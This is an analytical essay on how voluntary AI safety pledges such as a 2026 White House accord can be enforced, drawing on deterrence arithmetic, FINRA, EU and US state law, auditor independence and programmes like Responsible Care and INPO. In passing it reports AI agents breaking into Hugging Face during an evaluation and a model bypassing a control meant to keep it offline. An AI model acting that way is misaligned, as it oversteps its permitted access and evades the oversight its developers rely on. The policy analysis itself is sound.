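If a developer can earn an extra $30 million by releasing a model before finishing the required tests, the penalty needed to deter the developer depends on how likely it is to be imposed. It must exceed $300 million if the chance is 10%, but only $60 million if the chance is 50%.

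The chance of a penalty depends on every step from evidence to enforcement. Suppose evidence of a breach exists 80% of the time, the auditor gets to see it 50% of the time, the auditor recognises the breach 75% of the time, and the regulator acts on 50% of such findings. The chance of a penalty is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 15%, so a fine of $100 million has the same effect as a guaranteed loss of $15 million. Giving auditors full access would double this to $30 million, while auditors who recognised every breach from the evidence they already see would raise it only to $20 million.

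Mistaken penalties also weaken deterrence, because a developer that may be penalized even if it complies has less reason to comply. If 30% of cheating developers and 10% of honest ones end up paying $100 million, cheating adds only $20 million to a developer's expected penalties. If an appeal process cut the honest developers' risk to 2% without letting any cheating developers escape, cheating would add $28 million. Fair appeals can therefore strengthen deterrence, although companies can also use them to delay penalties.

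Fines work poorly against the largest dangers. No company can pay more than it owns, and one that expects its next model to give it a decisive lead may care little about a fine imposed three years later. Regulators need the power to block dangerous models before release.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump ordered federal agencies that day to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the company signatories were the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The accord has one page of text and one page of signatures.

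The Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes most of the central passage, which sets out four layers of checks.

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
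2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The text leaves open whether governments should later turn the four layers into law.

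The leading labs already had much of the first layer in place, but their controls sometimes failed (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). For example, the model behind the Hugging Face break-in had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet. The accord therefore mainly adds a promise to have other people check the controls and to give their reports to directors who can overrule management.

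The later steps are much weaker. None of the four layers requires a company to publish what its auditor finds. The accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) pointed out, and it names no government enforcer. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he also suggested a committee of about ten people would watch over the effort and said he would name someone to oversee the agreement. An overseer could supply some of the missing judgement, but only by seeing the auditors' reports, which the companies have not promised to hand over.

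A broken promise might still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. A case against a developer that advertised an independent audit it never had could be easy to make, but a case against one that hired a lenient auditor would be much harder. When Trump listed agencies that could deal with people who misuse AI, he mentioned the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but, as Duball noted, not the FTC.

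The administration sees light oversight as an advantage. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Huang saw no conflict between innovation and trust, because "Safety is how trust is earned." Founders and investors at a San Francisco technology event were delighted, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026). Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the accord a positive step in many ways but said it leaves other questions unanswered. Even Zuckerberg and Amodei described it as only a start.

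Critics object mainly to how much the companies can decide for themselves. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, argued that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only robust liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the risks. Two weeks before the signing, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argued in *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that voluntary commitments are a start but security will require enforceable standards and independent oversight.

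The critics are right about enforcement. In July 2023, seven companies made safety commitments to President Biden that called for outside oversight. Fortune (2023) noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. Three years later, the companies have added a board committee and an internal team, but both gaps remain.

Still, the accord has some value as a first contribution. Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the same promise as the companies that had been asking for stricter rules, so lawmakers who want to require audits can now quote that promise from all six companies. The planned industry standards body could also define a proper audit.

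### Federal tests behind closed doors

The US government has a separate, voluntary framework for testing frontier models but has not published it. In August, Fortune (2026) reported some of its terms. During a 30-day review, a submitted model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and the company's employees would have limited access to it. The framework could therefore give outside testers better access than the accord does. It might also delay a company's internal use of its model, which would set back a developer that relies on its newest model for research.

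The framework is weakest on publication. Londoño was much harsher about it than about the accord, objecting in the Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño* that voluntary, unpublished tests leave people with more questions than answers. Governments have good reasons to keep hacking tasks and weapons questions secret, but less reason to hide which models they tested, how long the review took and whether a developer made changes afterwards.

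A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* raises a different problem with Executive Order 14409, which provides for classified benchmarks. It argues that when one authority both sets the standards and verifies models against them, no qualified outsider can catch its errors. It recommends that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres to assess the standards, which would allow a second opinion while keeping the tests secret.

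### What FINRA can do that the accord cannot

FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers, carries out every step in the chain. Its examiners can demand records and testimony from any of its 3,000-plus member firms, and a broker who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry. If FINRA's enforcement staff find a serious breach, they can bring a case before a panel, usually a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The panel can censure, fine, suspend or expel a member. The public can look up a broker's disciplinary history in a free database.

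A brokerage firm that loses its case can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and finally to a federal court. The SEC, the government agency that oversees FINRA, can reduce or cancel the penalty. It also inspects FINRA and can change FINRA's rules.

FINRA's penalties work because brokerage firms can't avoid them by leaving. Nearly all of these firms have to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one, so an expelled firm loses most of its business. A company that left the White House accord would lose some goodwill but could still release its next model immediately.

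Copying this for AI would probably require a law that bars companies from releasing models above a certain capability threshold unless they belong to the new body. That law would have to survive constitutional challenges, because American courts limit how much public power Congress may give to a private organisation.

- In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against a law that gave a private authority power over horse racing, because the FTC had too little control of the authority's rules. Congress then gave the FTC the power to change them.
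- In November 2024 another appeals court ruled that FINRA probably can't expel a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision.
- In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a scheme in which a private company helps the Federal Communications Commission calculate charges that fund telephone and internet subsidies, because the agency makes the final decisions.

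A private AI body could probably investigate developers and propose penalties if a public agency could overrule it. But when the penalty is a halt to a dangerous release, the release could go ahead while the body waits for the agency. Congress could solve this by letting the agency itself order a short halt on the body's advice, with a quick appeal to a court.

The comparison also has practical problems. The SEC has several thousand staff and decades of experience with securities, and no American agency has similar resources for AI. Without a strong supervisor, a body like FINRA is just an industry association with the power to punish. A body funded by a few frontier developers would also have a financial reason to be lenient. If seven developers paid equal fees, expelling one would cost the body a seventh of its budget.

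FINRA's record also shows that an inspector can miss wrongdoing outside its authority. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was a FINRA member, but he ran a vast fraud through the same firm's investment advisory business, which FINRA had no authority to regulate. An AI body that examined models only before public release could similarly miss incidents during a developer's internal testing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during one of OpenAI's own evaluations.

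### Powers in European and American law

Governments have more power over developers than the accord suggests, though most of that power is in Europe. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that governments and companies broadly agree about frontier AI but disagree on key definitions and on what the rules should cover. Three laws matter most for enforcement.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
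|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement begins | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main enforcer | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Power to test a model | Yes | No | No |
| Power to restrict or withdraw a model | Yes | No | No |
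| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The EU has the most complete process for checking compliance and acting on breaches. The Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can fine developers for refusing to cooperate, so they can't escape a penalty just by hiding evidence. Developers have a right to be heard, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

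The Act has gaps. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A company could argue that this exemption covers an accident during an internal evaluation, although developers of the most capable models must manage risks that arise during development.

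California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if they don't follow it or if they make false statements about their risks. The state therefore enforces promises that used to be voluntary. But the law doesn't penalize weak promises, so a company that promises to test "where appropriate" is in less legal danger than one that promises 500 hours of testing. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to make the framework vaguer. Setting a required minimum for each framework would remove much of that temptation.

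The law also protects some employees who report serious dangers. This may be as important as the fines, since warnings inside a company are often the first evidence of a problem. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written by a working group the state's governor set up, recommended such protection and also supported incident reporting and third-party assessments. SB 53 includes incident reporting but does not require an outside audit, and developers only have to explain how they use outside assessors.

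New York's RAISE Act will add a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Both state laws are at risk because in December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and to attach conditions to some federal funding.

The next table uses the deterrence condition to compare the maximum fines. It gives the largest gain from a single violation that each fine would deter, assuming a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue.

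| Maximum fine | If the chance of paying is 10% | If the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| California: $1 million | $0.1 million | $0.5 million |
| New York, repeat violation: $3 million | $0.3 million | $1.5 million |
| EU: $1.5 billion | $150 million | $750 million |

This developer earns $1 million in about ten minutes. The American fines would hardly matter to it on their own, unless a court counted many violations. The publicity and the documents disclosed in a lawsuit could hurt it more. The European maximum is large enough to influence a release, but regulators seldom impose the maximum, and companies will judge the Commission by the fines it does impose.

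### Lawsuits, customers, insurers and stock exchanges

People who suffer harm can also sue, and the damages may be far larger than a state fine. OpenAI faces a class action in San Francisco over the Hugging Face incident. Duball reports that the plaintiffs accuse it of breaking a computer fraud law and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its planned stock market listing that it may face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent refused to let the government shield AI labs from liability. But a lawsuit normally comes after the harm, and courts may take years to decide who was responsible.

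Large customers can act sooner. A government that buys AI services could require an audit before signing a contract and cancel the contract if the developer fails a later audit. This requires no new law if existing purchasing rules allow such conditions. But the government must be willing to go without the product, which is difficult if only two or three companies can supply it. Official approval could also influence private buyers. Fortune reported that some open-weight companies feared customers would switch to "government-approved" closed models if the federal testing framework did not explicitly include open ones.

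Insurers can reward good practice with lower premiums. Suppose a policy covers a loss of $100 million, and a $300,000 audit reduces the annual chance of that loss from 2% to 1%. Expected claims fall by $1 million a year, so the insurer can offer a discount larger than the cost of the audit. This works best for common accidents with enough claims to set a price, such as an agent leaking customers' data. Insurers have no comparable record for a biological attack.

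Companies can already buy this kind of checking for ordinary business use. The start-up AIUC published AIUC-1, an audit standard for AI agents. AIUC and the American accountants' association AICPA now offer audits that combine a review of a company's data controls with quarterly tests of its agents. Quarterly tests suit products that change often, although a company could still release several updates between tests.

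Stock exchanges could use their listing rules to give AI developers' promises more force. The Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small American exchange for companies that plan far ahead, has proposed rules that could do this. An exchange can require a listed company to set up a board committee or publish certain information, and can remove the company if it doesn't comply. The timing is good because Anthropic is preparing to list and OpenAI has only delayed its plans to do so.

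But a developer that dislikes one exchange's rules can choose another. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress dealt with this problem by telling the SEC to make every American exchange require independent audit committees, so companies could not avoid the rule by switching exchanges. The accord's fourth layer could become binding in the same way, at least for developers that sell shares to the public. This approach would not cover private companies or foreign developers that list only at home.

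### What an outside review can do without legal powers

A developer can also invite an outside evaluator that has no legal powers. For example, a developer might publish a report claiming that its models pose a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The developer could then ask an independent evaluator to check the claim and publish the result.

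The result of a compliance check depends first on what the evaluator can see. If the developer's private records include incidents that its monitoring missed, an evaluator who sees only the published text would judge the developer too favourably.

The evaluator's reasons matter as much as its verdict. It might agree that the risk is low only because the models cannot yet do catastrophic damage. That would be weak evidence that later models are safe, because the argument gets weaker as models become more capable.

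A good review would also state what the evaluator could not rule out, which depends on how reliably the tests detect high risk. Suppose someone estimates before testing that there is a 20% chance the risk is high. If the method detects high risk 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance to about 2%. If it detects high risk only 40% of the time, the chance falls only to about 13%. A clean result from a weak method is therefore a poor reason to release a much stronger model.

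In such a review, an evaluator working with a cooperative developer could get access, gather evidence, judge it and publish the findings. But the evaluator couldn't fine the developer, delay a model or make the company repeat the work. If the developer ignored the findings, the evaluator could only complain in public or refuse to take part next time. Developers could also decline to be reviewed, so voluntary reviews provide little information about the companies that most need them.

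### Who pays and chooses the auditor

Under the accord, each company finds its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that the text doesn't define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was checking, or limit the audit so that it missed the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, independent reviews of the auditors' work and reports that state what the audit left out. His firm sells such audits and would benefit from these rules, but the gaps are easy to verify from the text.

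An auditor that depends on its client for future work has a reason to go easy on that client. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year after large accounting frauds. Congress then banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audit, and created a board to inspect audit firms. These companies still pay their auditors, but independent directors must hire them. The accord's board committee could also hire the auditor, although the text only requires it to receive reports and oversee repairs.

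*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) gives stronger evidence from an experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen half of 473 factories, the regulator instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less.

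The researchers made several changes at once, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from payment alone. A smoke measurement is also much easier to repeat than a judgement about whether an AI model is hiding its abilities. But the basic design would work for AI. Developers could pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue, and an independent manager could assign the auditors and have a second team repeat part of each audit.

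Another option is to hand over the money in advance. Meta funds the Oversight Board, which reviews its decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, through a trust from which Meta cannot withdraw the money. Two days after the accord, the board wrote to AI companies in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). The board's own design is a useful example, but it has two weaknesses. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts but can reject the broader changes it recommends, and the trust needs new money from time to time.

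Relying on developers for access can compromise an evaluator even if they don't pay it. METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though they have given it free use of models and computing credits. It still needs their permission to see unreleased models and private records, and a company could withdraw that permission after a harsh report. A legal right of access for qualified auditors would remove that risk.

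Few organisations can evaluate frontier models well, so choosing auditors at random would often select the same ones. Many of their staff have worked for developers or may want to, and a strict ban on past connections could exclude most of the people who know where problems are likely to be. Auditors could instead decline to audit any company they worked for in the past two years, and publish their fees, the limits the audited company set and any request to change their conclusions.

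## What voluntary safety programmes have achieved

The companies that signed the White House accord in September have barely begun to carry it out, so it has no results yet. Chemical companies and nuclear power operators have run voluntary safety programmes for decades, and researchers have studied whether membership changed their behaviour. The main difficulty in these studies is that companies usually choose whether to join, so members that are safer than non-members may have been safer before they joined.

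### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careful companies suffered for others' mistakes. In October 1989 the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Jennifer Nash, who compared the environmental codes of American trade associations, observed that such codes have emerged in industries the public considers unsafe or distrusts.

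Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed procedures rather than results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could decide by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the late 1990s.

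*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members of Responsible Care cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies. American factories that handle large amounts of toxic chemicals must report their releases to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every year. The study used reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 factories, which belonged to about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

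King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They then compared each facility's releases with their estimate of what a facility of its size would normally release in its branch of the industry. A company's relative emissions are the average of these differences across its facilities, with larger facilities counting for more.

Companies with high relative emissions were more likely to join the programme, as were large and well-known ones. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year on a scale where the standard deviation between companies was 0.8. After the programme began, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the rate for members rose by less than 2.

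The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so the association could have pointed to large reductions even if the programme had achieved nothing. The problem with the programme is visible only when members are compared with non-members.

That comparison has its own weakness, because the members chose to join. They may have reported their emissions more carefully than others, which would have made them look dirtier in 1990. King and Lenox also compared each company before and after it joined or left. The estimated effect was still negative, but no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left after 1990, so this test relied on little data. Even so, the 95% confidence interval for companies runs from about −0.15 to +0.01, which almost rules out a benefit. The equivalent estimate for single facilities does not rule out a small one.

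The study may understate the benefit of Responsible Care. The programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it and so pushed them to improve, which would make members look worse by comparison. It may also have reduced accidents, which the study did not measure.

A company with a poor record has a lot to gain from a badge that makes it look like everyone else, a problem economists call adverse selection. Once it has the badge, it faces less pressure to improve, which they call moral hazard. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses both, along with free riding, as challenges for any industry that tries to regulate itself. An AI standard that admits any company willing to sign would face the same problems.

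### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' belief that a serious accident at one plant could close all the others.

Every year or two, INPO sends each plant a team made up of its own inspectors and experienced staff from other operators. The team spends many days watching people work, then gives the plant's managers a list of problems and a grade. INPO does not publish the grades, but it reveals them to the chief executives at a yearly meeting, where an executive whose plant did badly has to face the people whose business that plant endangers.

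Poor grades also cost operators money. Their jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires them to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is backed by the threat of action from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO had twice disclosed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

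At Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure worked much better once the plant was losing money. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then judged the owner's recovery plan inadequate, and the company's two top executives left.

Rees concluded that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had greatly reduced the risk of accidents, and emergency shutdowns did become much rarer during the 1980s. But every American operator of a nuclear power plant joined INPO, so Rees had no non-members for comparison. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules and stationed more inspectors at plants after Three Mile Island. Nobody can say how much of the improvement would have happened without INPO, and severe accidents are too rare to settle the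 question.

Besides inspections, the two programmes differed in size and in how much their members competed. INPO had a few dozen members, against about 180 in the chemical association. Most nuclear operators were local monopolies whose prices were set by state regulators, so they could teach each other how to avoid faults without losing customers. Chemical companies competed with each other. Frontier AI has even fewer companies than nuclear power had, but they compete fiercely, and a developer that lets a rival's engineers inspect its work may give away valuable secrets. An AI version of INPO would therefore probably need inspectors who don't work for any developer.

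### Reviewing national pledges

Under the 2015 Paris climate agreement, each country decides for itself how far to cut its emissions and submits a new pledge every five years. Experts review its progress and other countries can ask questions, but nobody can fine a country that falls short. The effect on emissions is hard to measure because nobody can observe what countries would have done without the agreement.

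Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, made that comparison in a laboratory. They put 195 German students into groups of five. Each student had 5 chips worth €0.10 each and 15 chips worth €1 each, and could keep or contribute them. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, each member lost €20. Every chip above 50 reduced the chance of this loss by two percentage points, so a group that contributed all 100 had no chance of losing it.

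As in the earlier game with a very uncertain target, players had a reason to hold back, since each €1 chip above 50 was worth only €0.45 to the player who gave it. The group still did best if everyone gave all their chips.

The players first proposed a group target, and the median proposal became the target. They then pledged amounts and contributed in two stages. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding, and everyone could see what everyone else had done. In three of the four versions, players also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), but the grades did not affect earnings.

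| When players graded each other | Average change in proposed targets | Lowest and highest group contribution | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Baseline of 79 chips | 35 and 78 | None |
| After the pledges | +13 | 54 and 85 | 2.1 |
| Between the two contribution stages | +6 (not significant) | 30 and 92 | 3.3 |
| After the last contribution | +13 | 25 and 95 | 3.6 |

Review raised the targets in two versions and the pledges in all three, though some of the differences in pledges were only weakly significant. It did not clearly raise contributions. The largest increase, 19%, came when players knew the others would grade them at the end. That reduced the average chance of the loss from 84% to 62%, which would be worthwhile, but a difference this large would arise by chance about 11% of the time if review had no effect. Each version had only nine or ten groups, so the experiment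 could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Pledges did not reliably predict what players would give. Players who pledged little nearly always gave little, but those who pledged a lot sometimes gave little too. Other things being equal, a player who pledged one more chip gave about 0.3 more. A player who expected the others to give one more chip each gave about 0.8 more. A pledge may therefore help mainly by convincing others that they will not be giving alone, which works only as long as they believe the pledge.

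Free riders greatly reduced their groups' contributions. Of the 39 groups, 11 contributed at least 75 chips, and only one of those had a member who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage. The six worst groups averaged between one and two such members. Other players saw these low contributions and cut their own in the second stage.

In all four versions, players could see exactly what everyone had contributed, so the experiment tested only whether grades help when the facts are already public. The main reason to inspect AI developers is to uncover facts, and the experiment did not test whether that helps. Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that review did harm, and recommended combining it with other measures, such as trade arrangements that reward countries for taking part.

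### What AI companies did after signing

Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine more had joined them by July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if material it had published itself before 2025, rather than leaks or news reports, showed that it had done what it promised.

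The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest with 13%.

| Promise | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated images and sound | 92% | Half the companies made no such models and passed automatically |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
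| Protect model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |
| Share information with governments | 12.5% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements with the US AI Safety Institute |

The figure for model weights comes from the paper's abstract. The results section gives 22.9%, but the company scores listed there work out at about 17%.

These scores measure what companies publish, so a company with excellent security scores zero if it keeps the details private, which it may have good reason to do. Meta earned the point for protecting children because of its work with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Many of the promises were also vague. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of them. Random scoring that awarded points at the same overall rate would have produced agreement on about half.

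The study also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged about 45%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other companies 41%. These are nearly the same comparison, because the first seven signatories were the six Forum members plus Inflection AI, which scored 37%. The leading labs may have scored well because they already did much of this work, as Wang and colleagues suspected. To find out, someone would have to score the same companies before July 2023, or similar companies that never signed.

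Most of the evidence on the Seoul commitments is about safety frameworks, which each signatory promised to publish before the French summit in February 2025. METR's list of twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025 includes ten of the original sixteen signatories. The six missing from the list are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

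Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before they signed the Seoul commitments, so the commitments can't have prompted those. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first ones in February 2025, just as the deadline arrived. Their timing is probably the best evidence that a voluntary AI pledge changed what companies did. The companies had pledged to publish a particular document by a particular date, so anyone could see who had missed the deadline.

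A company can publish a framework without following it. METR's tally and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* both assess only what companies wrote. Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections is evidence that a company acted on its framework, but that framework predates the Seoul text.

### Company safety indices

A safety index is meant to discourage poor practice by making companies easy to compare. The summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies. Seven outside experts graded them on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and current harms. The grades are converted to scores from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

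Anthropic scored highest in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 safety ratings, with 2.66 (a C+), according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral AI received an F. A year earlier, the three highest scores in the institute's *AI Safety Index* were 2.64, 2.10 and 1.76. The top score hardly changed and the second and third rose a little, but the institute had changed some of the indicators, so these increases may not reflect safer behaviour.

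The grades are based largely on public policies, research and company disclosures. The institute also sent the companies a survey, but Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral AI did not answer it. A company that discloses little will tend to get a low grade even if it is careful. Grading this way is a fair means of encouraging openness, but it does not reliably show which companies are most dangerous.

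A company can describe its work very clearly and still have no convincing plan for controlling a much more capable model. In the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the best grade for sharing information was an A−, while the best for existential safety was a D.

| Assessment | Publication | Practice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Only as companies describe it | No |
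| METR's comparison of frameworks | Yes | No | No |
| Future of Life Institute | Yes, mostly | Partly, through the survey and disclosures | Partly, through documented harms |
| King and Lenox, for chemicals | No | No | Yes, reported emissions |

King and Lenox could compare the emissions of Responsible Care members and non-members because a law required both to report them in the same units. If they had only counted which companies adopted the codes, the programme would have looked like a complete success, since every member had to adopt them. AI has no equivalent public register. One could begin with simple figures, such as how many hours a bioweapon classifier was off or how many serious incidents a developer had during testing. It would have to include companies that had signed nothing, so that members could be compared with non-members.

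### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest pledge, the ten Dumfries House Principles on AI, dates from 4 December 2026. King Charles III had invited people from the AI industry to Dumfries House in Scotland that September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts policy discussions, then ran confidential talks on the text. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) states that the principles are not intended to prescribe a regulatory system.

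The text does not clearly bind anyone. The foundation lists staff from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the contributors. LaCasse calls several of these companies signatories in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, but the foundation's announcement does not. A company accused of breaking the principles could answer that it had only joined the discussion.

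Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the ten headings. Nobody could test a company against "AI is an essential engine of human progress", and "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" doesn't specify when a developer should stop. The practical implications under the headings are more useful, and outsiders could check at least three of them.

- People should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions, in areas such as health and justice. An auditor could count the appeals, measure how long people waited and see how often the human changed the decision. Hospitals and courts would hold most of these records, though, and they had no part in the companies' pledge.
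- Children need particular protection from manipulation. Testers could pose as 13-year-olds and record whether a chatbot pressures them to keep talking or to spend money. They would first need an agreed definition of manipulation.
- The text warns against building data centres without involving local people. Planning records would show whether a company consulted residents before it applied for permission.

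No organisation is responsible for making these checks. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies could not keep acting as though they alone decide what happens.

The White House accord now has deadlines, which the principles lack. LaCasse reports that its signatories must set up internal safety teams and arrange outside evaluations by 31 December, and have their controls and review committees in place by 31 January 2027. The penalty for missing a deadline is unknown, but people can at least ask which signatories missed it, as they can with the Seoul frameworks.

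### Entry, inspection, sanctions and regulators

| Programme | Entry conditions | Outside inspection | Sanctions | Regulator behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Join the trade association and adopt the codes | None required | Expulsion, never used | The EPA enforced pollution law, but not the codes |
| INPO | Operate a nuclear plant and accept inspections | Regular visits | Shame among peers, higher premiums, disclosure to the regulator | The NRC can close a plant |
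| Paris agreement | Ratify it and submit a pledge | Experts review reports | None for missing a pledge | None |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Agree to the text | None of the programme itself | None | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Sign and promise a framework | Left to each company | None | None at first; California and the EU now enforce related duties |
| Dumfries House Principles | Unclear | None | None | None |

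INPO is the programme most likely to have changed behaviour, and the only one in the table with both inspections and real sanctions. But it also had few members, little competition and a recent accident that had frightened all of them. One successful case cannot show which of these features mattered most.

Stricter entry conditions might have protected Responsible Care's reputation by keeping out the dirtiest companies, but the pollution would have continued. When safety depends on the weakest actor, as with bioweapon safeguards, a programme needs the worst performers inside it, so easy entry followed by strict inspection would suit it better than a difficult entrance test. INPO took in every operator, however badly run, and then inspected them all.

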